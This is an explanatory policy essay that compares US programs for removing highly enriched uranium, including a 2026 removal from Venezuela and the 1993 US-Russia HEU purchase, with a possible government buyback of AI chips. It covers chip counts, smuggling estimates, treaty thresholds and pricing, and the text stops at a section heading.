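# Where nuclear material removal fails as a model for buying back AI chips

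## What did nuclear removal programs do, and what would a chip buyback do?

Nuclear material removal means packing up weapons-usable uranium or plutonium and shipping it to a secure place for storage, dilution or disposal. The United States has done this around the world since the 1990s, mostly at research reactors and laboratories with no further use for the material. A chip buyback would apply a similar idea to AI chips, the processors on which companies train and run AI models. A government would pay the chips' owners to give them up. No government is known to have run a chip buyback, so anyone designing one has to draw on experience from other programs, such as nuclear material removal.

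Export controls and licences apply to chips that sellers have not yet shipped. They do little about the installed stock, meaning every AI chip already sold and now in use or storage, and the case for a buyback starts from that gap. Washington and Moscow were once in much the same position with uranium, which they had exported for decades before deciding they wanted it back.

### Why governments collect uranium

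Natural uranium is a mixture of isotopes, atoms of the same element with slightly different masses. Only uranium-235 readily sustains the chain reaction that reactors and bombs depend on, and it makes up less than 1% of the total. Enrichment raises that share. Uranium with less than 20% uranium-235 is called low-enriched uranium (LEU), which can fuel a reactor but cannot be used directly in a bomb. At 20% or more, it is highly enriched uranium (HEU), and the higher the enrichment, the less of it a weapon needs. Plutonium, which forms inside reactor fuel, can also be used to make bombs.

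The main barrier to building a nuclear weapon is getting the fissile material. Uranium isotopes behave almost identically in chemical reactions, so separating them takes an industrial plant full of centrifuges or something equally demanding. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) cites historical cases in which information about weapons design was not enough for a country to build a weapon. Enrichment capacity matters more because it largely determines a state's "breakout time", the minimum time it would need to make enough weapons-grade uranium for one bomb.

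Terrorist groups have no enrichment plants, so their realistic route to a nuclear bomb is material that someone else has already enriched. For decades, a good deal of that material sat in universities and research institutes, because most research reactors built in the 1960s and 1970s ran on highly enriched uranium (HEU). Each kilogram removed from a civilian site therefore lowers the chance that someone will steal or buy it for an improvised bomb, according to the Department of Energy's *Defense Nuclear Nonproliferation FY 2027 Congressional Justification*, the US budget request that covers the removal program.

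### One removal, from Caracas to South Carolina

Venezuela bought its only reactor, the RV-1, from the United States in 1956 under Atoms for Peace, a program that spread civilian nuclear technology abroad. The Venezuelan Institute for Scientific Research ran it outside Caracas until 1991, on American and British fuel. The United States took back 54 spent fuel assemblies in October 1998 and two more in November 1999, all containing American uranium, according to the International Panel on Fissile Materials' *HEU removed from Venezuela* (2026). The British fuel stayed for another 26 years. The DOE Office of Environmental Management's *SRS Supports NNSA in Landmark Venezuelan Fuel Receipt Mission* (2026) lists the remaining material as 20 British assemblies, two American fuel plates and six coupons (small test pieces).

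Together these held 13.5 kg of uranium that only just counted as HEU. It was "enriched to just above 20%", in wording that the International Panel on Fissile Materials reproduces, and contained about 2.7 kg of uranium-235, all of it in spent fuel. The US government still mounted an urgent international operation to remove it.

Political change created the opportunity to remove the fuel. In January 2026, the Trump administration ousted and arrested President Nicolás Maduro, four months before the work described in *NNSA removes HEU from legacy Venezuelan research reactor* (Nuclear News, 2026). The US energy secretary visited in February and raised the fuel with the Venezuelans. *Highly Enriched Uranium Removed from Venezuela* (The Aviationist, 2026) reports that Venezuela formally asked the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the UN body that inspects civilian nuclear material, for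 help getting rid of the fuel, and the United States then agreed to take custody.

In March a team from the contractor that runs the Savannah River Site, a nuclear complex in South Carolina, inspected the reactor. It had to find out what equipment was on hand, what was missing and, as its program manager put it, "whether everything would fit". The team also worked out which permits and safety documents each country would require. Less than six weeks after that first visit, American and Venezuelan technicians had moved the fuel from the reactor into a spent fuel cask, a heavily shielded transport container supplied by the United States. They surveyed the cask for radiation and checked its documents against Savannah River's rules for accepting material.

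The Venezuelan military guarded the cask on the road to Puerto Cabello, a port about 100 miles away. World Nuclear News reports in *Joint effort sees research reactor fuel removed from Venezuela* that the IAEA kept its safeguards on the uranium throughout, so it remained under international accounting from the reactor to the American site.

The material then travelled by sea on a purpose-built ship owned by a subsidiary of Britain's Nuclear Decommissioning Authority. Because the carrier was British, Britain's Office for Nuclear Regulation had to assess the security plan and approve the shipment (*ONR security inspectors oversee uranium nuclear fuel transportation*, 2026). Ministers also had to accept the financial risk of an accident. Shanks notified Parliament of this liability in *Nuclear Decommissioning Authority and Nuclear Transport Solutions Project* (2026), and The Aviationist puts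 it at up to £10 billion.

The ship reached Charleston in early May. After another radiation survey, the cask went overland to Savannah River, where it is now in storage. In the last step, still to come, H Canyon, a chemical plant on the site, is to dissolve the spent fuel, recover the HEU and dilute it to make high-assay low-enriched uranium. Several new reactor designs need this grade of LEU, which is enriched to just under the 20% limit. Diluting HEU to LEU is called downblending.

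The State Department said the mission finished "more than two years faster than originally planned", according to *Britain takes part in nuclear security mission in Venezuela* in the UK Defence Journal. That pace is a poor guide to other removals, since the mission followed a change of government that the United States had brought about. Even though everyone wanted the material gone, removing a single small load required three governments, a UN agency, a special ship, a regulator's approval and a plant able to receive the fuel.

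The National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the branch of the Department of Energy that led the removal from Venezuela, reported no payment to the country and described the uranium as surplus since the reactor's research ended in 1991. For other removals, the Department of Energy lists replacement low-enriched uranium (LEU) "or other incentives" among the ways to persuade a holder to give up its material. "Buying back" is therefore a loose description of these removals, because some of the uranium was traded and some was given to whoever would take it away.

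### What the total of 7,350 kilograms includes

NNSA (2026) reports that since 1996 its nonproliferation office and that office's predecessors have "removed or confirmed the disposition of" more than 7,350 kg of HEU and plutonium from dozens of countries. That total includes both material that was removed, as in Venezuela, and material that stopped being a danger in some other way, without being shipped to the United States. Norway will soon be an example of the second kind, because the Department of Energy plans to ship a mobile processing system there and downblend the country's remaining HEU on site.

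The program covers fresh HEU and HEU already used in reactors, whether supplied by the United States or another country, along with plutonium separated from spent fuel. The figure adds these together by weight, so a kilogram of barely enriched spent fuel from Caracas counts the same as a kilogram of fresh weapons-grade metal, which would be far more useful to a thief. World Nuclear News cites a separate IAEA count of more than 6,930 kg, which covers only HEU and also mixes material sent home with material "otherwise dispositioned". Subtracting one number from the other is not a reliable way to find the amount of plutonium, since the two agencies may not be counting the same operations.

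By industrial standards, 7,350 kg of uranium is a tiny quantity, which would take up less than half a cubic metre as solid metal. It averages about 245 kg a year over thirty years, and recent operations have been much smaller. A joint US-Japanese team removed a little over 30 kg from three Japanese sites in 2022, and the Venezuelan load added about 0.2% to the total. The target for the 2027 budget year is 15 kg.

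### AI chips and how to count them

Sastry and colleagues define an AI chip as a high-end, data-center-grade processor meant for AI work. Most AI chips descend from graphics processing units (GPUs), which were first built to draw images on screens. Around 2010 to 2012, researchers found that GPUs were also very good at training neural networks, and developers of the most advanced models now use thousands of AI chips at a time. Nvidia's H100 is the usual reference chip. It draws 700 watts, and sixteen of them cost about $500,000 in 2025, or roughly $31,000 each.

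Chips appeal to people who want to regulate AI for reasons that also apply to uranium. They are physical objects, so a government can keep them from a buyer. A large collection of them uses enough electricity to be noticeable. Only a handful of companies can make them, and some steps in the manufacturing chain have a single supplier. AI development also needs data and algorithms, but anyone can copy those and send them across a border in seconds.

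Chips are harder to count than uranium because they vary widely in performance and each generation outperforms the last. Analysts therefore use the H100-equivalent, a unit of computing capacity equal to one Nvidia H100. A newer chip with two and a half times the capacity of an H100 counts as 2.5, while five older chips, each with a fifth of an H100's capacity, count as one in total. A buyback would need to track both total capacity and the number of chips to find and collect, but H100-equivalents measure only capacity.

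Capacity matters because it determines how quickly an owner can train a model. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, work this out for training runs of 10^24 arithmetic operations, somewhat below the scale of many strong models of 2025. If *N* is the number of H100-equivalents and each performs about 10^15 operations a second, the time needed is

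10^24 ÷ (*N* × 10^15) = 10^9 ÷ *N* seconds.

With 100,000 H100-equivalents, that comes to under three hours. With 1,000 it is about twelve days, with sixteen about two years, and with a single H100 32 years. One chip is close to harmless by this measure, and the concern is accumulation. Chips resemble uranium in that respect, since a few grams of uranium are a laboratory sample but a few tens of kilograms can be enough for a weapon.

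### Destroy, relocate or refit

"Buyback" could refer to three quite different programs.

If a government bought chips and destroyed them, the world's computing capacity would fall by the capacity of those chips, at least until somebody made more. The nearest nuclear counterpart is downblending, but power companies can still use downblended uranium as fuel, while a shredded processor has only scrap value.

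A buyback could instead buy chips and move them to a site where inspectors can monitor how they are used. This is closest to the shipment of nuclear material from Puerto Cabello to Savannah River. The chips keep running, so computing capacity stays the same, but their owner can no longer use them in secret. In a variant, the program pays only for the move, and legal ownership doesn't change.

A buyback program could also buy chips, or the servers that hold them, refit them with monitoring or locking features, and then return or resell them. This is roughly like converting a reactor to run on low-enriched uranium (LEU), because the equipment keeps working but is harder to misuse.

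Of these, only destruction reduces the number of working chips. A government worried about the world's total computing power would have little reason to pay for the other two, while one worried about hidden training runs might find destruction wasteful.

Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a California nonprofit that regards superhuman AI as a threat to human survival, included an offer of this kind in a draft treaty published in November 2025. Under the draft, the United States and China would lead a coalition that bans training runs above 10^24 operations and monitors those between 10^22 and 10^24. To make the ban enforceable, any networked cluster or other set of chips with more than 16 H100-equivalents would have to be kept in a monitored facility. An appendix describes ways to locate chips and consolidate them in these facilities, under headings that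 include "Storage and Compensation Programs".

In the single-paragraph passage, governments "can purchase chips outright" and place them in monitored facilities, or owners can keep control of their chips and house them there. Cheap electricity could make the arrangement more attractive. Governments may also buy broken chips at a reduced price and certify their destruction, so that nobody repairs them and uses them somewhere unmonitored. In the terms used above, working chips would be relocated, with or without a sale, and only broken ones destroyed. The passage includes no prices or funding source for the purchases.

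The draft offers compensation to persuade small holders to come forward, not to buy up the world's computing power, and backs the offer with mandatory reporting, inspections and sting operations. Data centers with more than 10,000 H100-equivalents are its first priority, but most of them would keep operating where they are, with monitoring equipment added. Clusters of fewer than 1,000 would have to move. The institute's team rates compensation within a country as very useful for clusters of about 16 to 100 H100-equivalents and somewhat useful at 1,000, and leaves the entry blank for 10,000 and 100,000.

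A clause in the same draft looks more like the Venezuelan operation and involves no purchase. A country leaving the agreement would have to give twelve months' notice. During that time, it would have to send its larger chip clusters and equipment such as advanced chip-making machines to a place abroad that the coalition's governing council approves, or make them permanently inoperable. If it then pursued superintelligence, it could face sanctions, sabotage or, as a last resort, military strikes.

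### Where the comparison comes from

The comparison between chips and uranium predates the idea of buying chips back. Sastry and colleagues explained it in a short appendix in 2024. Miners extract ore, and enrichment plants turn it into material for power plants or bombs. Similarly, factories turn raw materials into chips, and training on those chips produces a model that may be useful or harmful. Both processes are slow, expensive and possible to monitor. The appendix draws on nuclear record-keeping, serial numbers, export controls, remote monitoring and IAEA inspections, and suggests tracking chips in similar ways from the factory to the data center. It mentions rules on disposing of nuclear material, but doesn't discuss removal programs or paying owners for what they hold.

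The analogy is hard to extend to removal. According to a footnote in the appendix, chips do the processing, so a chip is more like a centrifuge than like uranium, and a data center is more like an enrichment plant. Theedge counterpart of enriched uranium is a trained model, which is a file and can be copied. Once the team took the RV-1's fuel out of Caracas, the fuel was gone, but if a government took away a company's chips, the company would still have every model it had already trained. Running those models takes far less computing than training them did. The appendix acknowledges that the release of model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, has no obvious nuclear parallel.

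If the footnote is right, a lesser-known branch of the same US program may be the better precedent. That branch, Nuclear Infrastructure Threat Reduction, helps partner countries dispose of sensitive equipment at research reactors they are closing, so that nobody can sell or divert it. But the uranium shipments have the longer record and the published totals, and they are the part of the program that most obviously resembles a chip buyback.

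The wider literature has also focused on other parts of nuclear history. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons for AI from the nuclear field. They cover the early years of the bomb and the first attempts to control it, deterrence and strategy, international institutions and treaties, and domestic safety regulation. Many discuss an "IAEA for AI", often to explain why it would not work. Material removal is not among the themes Hatz identifies, though some of the works may mention it in passing.

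The omission is a little odd because one of the proposals in the review, "Chips for Peace", is modeled on Eisenhower's Atoms for Peace. It would share the benefits of AI with countries that accept limits on the technology. Venezuela got its reactor through Atoms for Peace, and removal programs exist in large part because of nuclear material left over from that era. Anyone who uses Atoms for Peace as a model therefore has some reason to look at the removal programs too.

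Hatz also answers the objection that AI and nuclear technology are too different to compare. On this view, finding that a successful nuclear policy would fail for AI is useful if we can identify which difference is responsible. Five differences could explain why a chip buyback would fail where nuclear removal worked: how many holders there are and whether anyone can trace what each has; price, since uranium and processors may not hold their value in the same way; how much owners would lose by giving up the material or chips; who has the authority to agree to a sale; and whether new production would replace what the government bought.

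## How many holders are there, and could anyone show that nothing was left?

Civilian highly enriched uranium (HEU) has always had few holders. The world has built fewer than a thousand research reactors since the 1940s, and only some of them ran on HEU, so at most hundreds of reactor sites have ever held it. Several dozen reactors still use it, more of them in Russia than in any other country. By the end of the 2010s, more than thirty countries had given up all their HEU, and NNSA added Venezuela to that list in May 2026. The Department of Energy plans more reactor conversions and more removals from partner countries in the 2027 budget year.

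AI chips number in the millions, but outsiders can only estimate the total. The most detailed public figures come from Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI computing power. In January 2026, Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer* put the total sold at more than 15 million H100-equivalents. By May the figure was around 20 million, according to Josh You's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026). Most of the data behind these totals stops at the end of 2025, so the stock is larger now.

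The number of owners and buildings a government would have to deal with is a better measure of a buyback's difficulty than the number of chips, since a single data center can hold 100,000 chips. Comparing hundreds of nuclear sites with millions of chips therefore exaggerates the difficulty. The other question is how much computing power would be left over once the government had dealt with the large owners and buildings.

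### Chips, equivalents and owners

Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* converts chips into H100-equivalents by the peak number of 8-bit operations each can perform per second, so neither of Epoch's totals is a count of physical chips.

The number of chips can be far higher than the number of H100-equivalents. Nvidia deliberately weakened the H20 to comply with American export rules for China. *The H20 Problem*, from the Washington think tank IFP, puts $16 billion of H20 orders at more than 1.3 million chips. A note in Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) converts almost $18 billion of H20s into about 220,000 H100-equivalents. At that rate, an H20 counts as roughly 0.15 of an H100, and the 1.3 million chips come to about 200,000 H100-equivalents, the same capacity as about 80,000 of Nvidia's newer B200s. A government buying capacity would budget for 200,000 H100-equivalents, but its collection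 crews would have to find and sign for 1.3 million chips.

The totals are also uncertain. Most of Epoch's 90% confidence intervals for particular chips span about a factor of two. Epoch covers only the five largest designers and doesn't subtract chips that owners have retired, though it expects retirements to have made little difference so far. The chip companies have exact sales figures but don't consistently publish them.

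Most AI computing power belongs to the hyperscalers, the few very large cloud and internet companies that build most of the world's data centers. According to Epoch AI's *Hyperscalers control most compute*, Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together owned 71% of it at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. Google alone had about 5 million H100-equivalents, a quarter of the world total, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026). All Chinese companies together had just over 5% of the total, not counting smuggled chips.

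A government that wanted to reach the owners of most AI computing power would need to contact only five companies, all of them American, whereas the removal program had to negotiate with dozens of countries for a few tonnes of material. The five companies would be easy to find, but they might be unable or unwilling to sell.

Counting the companies that use the chips would give a different list. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates that OpenAI was using about 1.7 million H100-equivalents in December 2025 and Anthropic about 1.2 million, but both rent nearly all of that capacity from cloud companies. Adding their share to the hyperscalers' would count the same chips twice.

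The 29% outside the five hyperscalers comes to nearly 6 million H100-equivalents. Some of it belongs to other large, well-known owners, such as the cloud company CoreWeave and Elon Musk's xAI. But Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* puts "a significant minority" of the world's computing power under "Other", and it doesn't break down holdings by country. In a stock of 20 million, 1% is 200,000 H100-equivalents. That could be two very large data centers or 12,500 clusters of sixteen, and no published data show how the smallest holdings are divided.

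### Searching by cluster size

Scher and colleagues build their draft treaty around this difference between large and small holdings. In an appendix, they sort clusters by size and give the time each size would need to reach the treaty's two training limits. Monitoring starts at 10^22 operations, and the ban starts at 10^24. They also set a date by which authorities should have registered clusters of each size, and rate eleven ways of finding them. The last column below lists the methods they rate "very useful" for a government searching its own territory.

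| H100-equivalents | Time to 10^22 | Time to 10^24 | Registered by | Very useful domestic methods |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 100 seconds | 2.8 hours | Day 1 | Mandatory reporting, supply-chain records, inspections, satellites, interviews |
| 10,000 | 17 minutes | 1.2 days | Day 1 | The same five |
| 1,000 | 2.8 hours | 12 days | Day 10 | Mandatory reporting, supply-chain records, inspections, interviews |
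| 100 | 1.2 days | 117 days | Day 100 | Mandatory reporting, inspections, interviews, compensation, sting operations, black-market monitoring |
| 16 | 7.3 days | 2 years | Year 2 | Mandatory reporting, compensation, sting operations, black-market monitoring |
| 1 | 117 days | 32 years | Never | None |

The deadline for registering a cluster is close to the time the cluster would need to reach the illegal limit. A cluster of 1,000 chips would need about twelve days, and authorities have ten days to register it. For 100 chips the figures are 117 and 100 days, and for sixteen chips both are about two years. Only the largest sites could cross the limit before anyone reached them, and governments already know about most of those sites.

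Large sites are easy to find. By the team's account, a facility with more than 10,000 H100-equivalents usually has its own electrical substations and gives off enough heat to be detected from above. It also employs many people inspectors can interview, from AI researchers to air-conditioning technicians. Ten thousand H100s draw 7 megawatts, and Epoch estimates that a whole data center uses roughly twice as much power as its chips.

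None of this helps much with small clusters. For clusters of 100 or fewer, the team gives no rating to satellites and power monitoring, and lowers supply-chain records to "somewhat useful". The remaining methods are mostly police work and persuasion, including compensation, which would amount to a buyback.

A second table in the appendix covers the harder job of convincing other countries that a government has declared everything. The table omits sting operations because running them across a border would infringe on sovereignty. Whistleblowers go from somewhat useful to very useful at every size above a single chip, since even a secretive state project needs staff. Compensation is rated only somewhat useful for clusters of any size. The team doesn't explain that rating, but the likely reason is that a government's offer to buy chips will not bring forward chips that the same government has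 hidden. A buyback can therefore help a state account for the chips on its own territory without doing much to reassure its rivals.

The team expects to register most chips quickly, though registering most clusters would take much longer. Its projection assumes that cluster sizes follow a Pareto distribution, in which a few very large clusters hold most of the chips. That assumption is probably right for most of the stock. But the curve was fitted to data on AI supercomputers, so its estimates for small clusters, which would take up most of a buyback's effort, are extrapolations.

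### Why the line is at sixteen

The reasoning behind the threshold of sixteen H100-equivalents appears in notes to a similar draft treaty on the companion website to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a 2025 book by two leaders of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute.

The argument rests partly on the training time in the table, which assumes chips running at half their peak speed, described in the notes as "realistic but optimistic". According to the notes, training on sixteen H100s probably poses little risk, provided that the treaty also bans research into better methods. The argument also rests on public tolerance, since very few private individuals own half a million dollars' worth of H100s and nobody would exceed the limit by keeping a few old games consoles.

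The rest of the argument is about what inspectors could manage. The notes rate data centers with 100,000 chips as easy to find, those with 10,000 as probably still fairly easy, those with 1,000 as uncertain, and those with fewer than 100 as likely to be quite difficult. The institute set the threshold at sixteen partly because anything lower looked even less feasible, though it says the threshold might have to drop to eight. For loose chips below the threshold, governments would only have to make a "reasonable effort" to monitor sales and notice new clusters forming.

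Sixteen is therefore a compromise between what would be safe and what someone could enforce. It also relies on training times that depend on two assumptions. The first is that each cluster works alone, and better methods for training across many sites would weaken it. The second is that 10^24 operations will produce about the same capability next year as they do now, which has not been true so far. The ban on research is meant to make the second assumption hold.

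### How a nuclear account closes

The IAEA's threshold for nuclear material is the "significant quantity", roughly the amount from which someone might be able to make one nuclear explosive, allowing for losses during production. It is 25 kg of uranium-235 in the form of HEU, or 8 kg of plutonium. The uranium-235 in the Venezuelan fuel was about a ninth of a significant quantity.

The purpose of nuclear accounting is to notice if that much goes missing. A site's operator and the inspectors work from the same sum:

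material unaccounted for = opening stock + receipts − shipments − closing stock

The first three terms come from records, and the last from a physical inspection. If a store opened the year with 10 kg of uranium, received 2 kg and shipped 5 kg, there should be 7 kg left. If the inspectors find 6.9 kg, they have 0.1 kg to explain. In a working reactor, they also have to allow for the uranium-235 it has used up, which they calculate from its operating history.

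How closely the accounts balance depends on the form of the material. Powders, liquids and scrap have to be weighed and then assayed to measure what share of the uranium is uranium-235. Every measurement has some error. At a plant that processes 5,000 kg of uranium-235 a year, an error of half a percent is 25 kg, which is one significant quantity. Accounting at big processing plants is therefore hard, and the accounts never balance exactly.

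Research reactors, where most removals take place, are a much easier case. Their fuel comes as separate assemblies or plates, each with an identity and a recorded uranium content, so inspectors mostly count items and check them against a list. There is more than one such list, because the supplier has export records, the operator keeps its own accounts, and the country reports its holdings to the IAEA. The few American plates and test coupons left behind in Caracas in the 1990s were still in the records when a ship came to collect them in 2026.

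Because of that record, "cleared of HEU" means that all declared or recorded material has gone, apart from any trace amounts too small to matter. Material that nobody ever wrote down could remain. The Department of Energy can still put "Norway's remaining HEU" in a budget document and expect readers to know which uranium it means, but no agency could refer to a country's AI chips that way.

### Sales records and missing chips

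Chips should be easier to account for than uranium in one respect. They are whole objects with serial numbers, while uranium has to be assayed and can stick to the inside of pipes. If every owner had reported its chips from the day it bought them, counting would be enough to account for all of them.

Chip owners have had no such duty. Scher and colleagues would instead collect sales records from chip designers such as Nvidia, AMD and Huawei, and from companies that build chips into servers, such as Dell, Supermicro and Lenovo. These records show who bought a chip, but not necessarily who has it now. The first buyer may not even be a user. Epoch notes that chip companies often record a sale when they deliver to a server assembler, who then sells the finished machine to someone else.

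Epoch's smuggling report describes a large gap between the chips one company imported and the chips later found in its servers. Bloomberg reported that Megaspeed, a cloud company in Singapore, had imported at least 136,000 Nvidia processors since 2023. When Nvidia catalogued the company's servers, it found the equivalent of about 86,000. That leaves about 50,000 chips unaccounted for, more than a third of the total. The gap isn't proof of smuggling, and Epoch's model allows for none of those chips having reached China. But an inspector who found a third of a reactor's fuel missing would have an international incident to report, while the Megaspeed gap came to light through journalism.

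Epoch estimated in two ways how many chips have been smuggled into China. On the export side, it gathered indictments and press investigations from 2024 and 2025, which allege that about 157,000 chips, or 282,000 H100-equivalents, were diverted or went missing. Nearly nine-tenths of that capacity comes from two cases, Megaspeed and a group of Supermicro employees whom American prosecutors accuse of diverting $2.5 billion of hardware. Epoch then lowered the total to account for allegations that may be false or exaggerated, and raised it to account for undetected smuggling. The median estimate was about 530,000 H100-equivalents, with a 90% interval from 180,000 to 1.6 million.

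On the Chinese side, Epoch multiplied the number of gray-market sellers by the number of chips each might sell. For 2024, it assumed 38 to 150 sellers, each handling about 200 to 12,000 chips a year, and added an allowance for buyers who make their own arrangements. This gave a higher median, about 700,000, and an even wider interval. Epoch then combined the two estimates into its headline figure of 660,000 H100-equivalents smuggled by the end of 2025, with a 90% interval of 290,000 to 1.6 million. That is about 466,000 physical chips.

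The result depends heavily on a guess about what share of smuggling is detected. Epoch's median is about a quarter, taken from research on tax evasion and corporate fraud. Its report gives the range as 10% to 80% in the main text and 10% to 60% in a footnote. For the same known cases, a rate of 10% implies eight times as much smuggling as a rate of 80%. The final interval is probably also too narrow. Averaging two estimates shrinks the spread, which is justified only if they are independent, and these two share several cases.

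Other estimates are similar. The Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, put the 2024 figure at about 136,000 chips, compared with Epoch's 169,000. But Epoch used part of CNAS's method, so the agreement is weaker support than it looks. News reports are better evidence that the trade is large. CNAS (2025) counted six outlets that had independently found signs of large-scale smuggling.

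Epoch estimates that 660,000 H100-equivalents is about 3% of the world's AI computing power, with an interval from a little over 1% to about 7%. A government will not find most of those chips through sellers' records. Some may be in large Chinese data centers, which the authorities there could find fairly easily if they wanted to. Others were sold in small lots. The New York Times interviewed a vendor whose customers typically ordered 200 or 300 chips at a time. Orders of that size would put many buyers in the range where Scher and colleagues expect the search to get difficult.

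### Plan A's 98.5%

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting organization, has given a numerical estimate of how complete a search for chips could be. Its scenario *AI 2040*, published in July 2026, recommends a course called Plan A, in which the United States and China agree to control AI development together. They take joint control of new chip production, locate all existing chips, and move those chips to data centers that both sides can audit.

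The project estimates that the two governments could track down 98.5% of existing chips. Scott Alexander, who wrote some of the scenario's text, summarizes the reasoning in *Introducing Plan A* (2026), a post on his blog Astral Codex Ten. Most chips are in enormous data centers that are hard to hide, and investigators could trace the rest through the customer records of companies such as Nvidia and its manufacturer TSMC. The other 1.5% is what could stay hidden in the worst case, if one side had cheated as much as it could.

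The 98.5% figure is hard to reconcile with the smuggling estimates. If customer records no longer track about 3% of the world's computing power because of smuggling, investigators can use them to find at most about 97%. To reach 98.5%, they would have to find at least half of the smuggled chips in some other way. That could happen, since the plan assumes that the Chinese government has signed the deal and is searching its own territory, but the estimate would then depend on Chinese cooperation as much as on records.

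A chip inspectorate also couldn't show that it had found 98.5% of the chips without knowing how many there were to begin with. Nuclear inspectors get their total from decades of declarations that they have checked along the way. A chip inspectorate would have to reconstruct its total from company records, and an error of two percentage points would be larger than the entire amount Plan A allows to go missing.

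Friedman makes a related objection in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*. Plan A's supporters call its verification "trustless", meaning that it would work even if each side expected the other to cheat. Friedman replies that both sides would still have to trust the inspectors, their equipment, and the first declarations of how much computing power each side has. He adds that the project's own assessment lists core work on physical inspection and honest reporting as not started or not on track, while in the scenario nearly all of the world's computing power is accounted for in about three years. This is a stronger argument against the timetable than against the 98.5% figure, which might be reachable given ten years and two willing governments.

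### How much could go missing?

If the nuclear program had recovered only 98.5% of its total of roughly 7,350 kg, about 110 kg would still be missing. If all of that were weapons-grade uranium, it would be enough for about four bombs by the IAEA's measure. The program exists to keep terrorists from getting one, so this would be a failure. The danger would also last, because uranium-235 has a half-life of about 700 million years, so a kilogram lost in 1970 is as dangerous now as it was then.

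The AI Futures Project can accept a 1.5% gap because it reasons about relative strength. Under Plan A, the monitored data centers keep running and improving, so a covert project falls further behind every year. In the scenario, the covert project has about 500,000 H100-equivalents in a world with about 200 million at the start of 2029. The AI Futures Project calculates that the cheats would need more than a decade to turn the missing chips into a decisive advantage.

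The draft treaty from Scher and colleagues lacks this safeguard, because it stops everyone else and a hidden cluster would therefore not fall behind. If the world's stock is 20 million H100-equivalents, 1.5% of it is 300,000, nearly 19,000 times the treaty's threshold. Working as a single cluster, they could complete an illegal training run in about an hour. In the online discussion of *AI 2040*, one of the scenario's authors accepted a version of this point, writing that a secret project with 100,000 processors would bring little strategic advantage under Plan A but might bring one under a long global halt in which governments had dismantled the chip industry.

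A less worried commenter in the same discussion argued that processors probably wear out after about five years of use, that a hidden project could not buy new ones if the factories were gone, and that spies would have a good chance of finding it. Chips do differ from uranium in wearing out, but Epoch says only that they generally work for several years and that the exact figure is disputed.

Better software, however, would make small holdings matter more. Alexander warns that AI systems that need a city-sized data center today may need only "academic-grade hardware" in the future, and that this kind of agreement becomes impossible once anyone could have a few dangerous machines in scattered places. The IAEA has never faced this problem, because its 25 kg threshold comes from physics and has barely needed revising in decades. A safe limit for unmonitored chips would have to fall each time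 somebody found a more efficient way to train a model. The treaty anticipates revisiting its limit of sixteen for much the same reason.

How complete a buyback must be therefore depends on its purpose. To retire a large share of the world's computing power, a government could negotiate with five companies and never learn who owned the last 2%. To rule out secret training during a halt, it would have to find the last few thousand small owners, with no register to check them against. It could not tell whether the chips people brought in were most of what existed or only the ones they were willing to sell.

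## What is a fair price when one stock keeps its value and the other may not?

A buyer can price highly enriched uranium (HEU) by estimating what it would cost to make the same reactor fuel from scratch. That price changes slowly because the uranium doesn't spoil and no better version replaces it each year. An AI chip is worth what it can still earn, and estimates of that differ widely. In 2026, one investment adviser estimated the profitable life of Nvidia's H100 at about three years, while a cloud company was renting out the H100's predecessor on contracts that run until the chips are nine years old.

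### How Russia's warhead uranium got a price

The largest purchase of HEU in history happened outside the removal program. In February 1993 the United States and Russia signed the HEU Purchase Agreement, under which Russia would dilute 500 tonnes of HEU from dismantled Soviet weapons to low-enriched uranium (LEU) and sell the LEU to the United States over twenty years. The 500 tonnes weighed 68 times as much as all the material the removal program has dealt with since 1996, and the two governments counted it as equivalent to about 20,000 warheads. The buyer was the United States Enrichment Corporation (USEC), which the American government owned until 1998, and the seller was Tenex, a Russian state export company.

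Bomb-grade uranium has no open market, but reactor fuel does, and the negotiators used that market to set a price. A power company that wants fuel buys natural uranium and pays an enrichment plant to raise its share of uranium-235. Plants charge by the separative work unit (SWU), which measures the effort of separating the isotopes. To make one kilogram of LEU at 4.4%, the contract's reference grade, a plant needs about 10 kg of natural uranium and 6 SWU, if it leaves 0.3% uranium-235 in the waste. The opening prices in the 1994 contract were $28.50 per kilogram of natural uranium and $82.10 per SWU, so a kilogram of LEU cost

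(9.98 × $28.50) + (6.04 × $82.10) ≈ $780.

A kilogram of 90% HEU, diluted with uranium at 1.5%, makes about 30.5 kg of this LEU. The price of the HEU therefore works out to roughly $23,800 a kilogram, or $11.9 billion for the full 500 tonnes, close to the $12 billion officials quoted at the time. Ignoring inflation, a kilogram of the HEU cost less than an H100 did in 2025.

This method works because the enrichment stays in the metal. Soviet plants had done the work decades earlier, and an American power company could use the result as if it were new. Over the twenty years of deliveries, radioactive decay destroyed about two parts in a hundred million of the uranium-235. Enrichment prices did change, falling by more than two-thirds in the years after the 2011 Fukushima accident, and have since recovered. An owner of HEU takes that market risk, but the material doesn't become obsolete.

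Even with a sound formula, the two sides argued about money for years. American trade restrictions made it hard for USEC to sell the natural uranium contained in the LEU, so it paid promptly only for the enrichment. In 1996 Congress had USEC give Russia an equal amount of natural uranium instead of paying for it, but Russia could not find enough buyers either and suspended deliveries in 1998. The next year the US government paid $325 million for the natural uranium from two years of shipments, and three Western companies agreed to market much of the rest. In 2002 USEC and Tenex also stopped bargaining over the enrichment price and tied it to market prices over the previous three years, less a discount.

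By the time the last shipment arrived in December 2013, Russia had received about $17 billion, or roughly $34,000 for each kilogram of HEU. The fuel had generated around a tenth of America's electricity for much of the program. Most of the money came from power companies, which bought the fuel from USEC because they needed it, and the main exception was the $325 million.

At that average price, the removal program's total of 7,350 kg would be worth at most $250 million. The true value is lower, because the total includes plutonium, which has no comparable market, and a good deal of spent fuel.

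### Why spent fuel has a negative price

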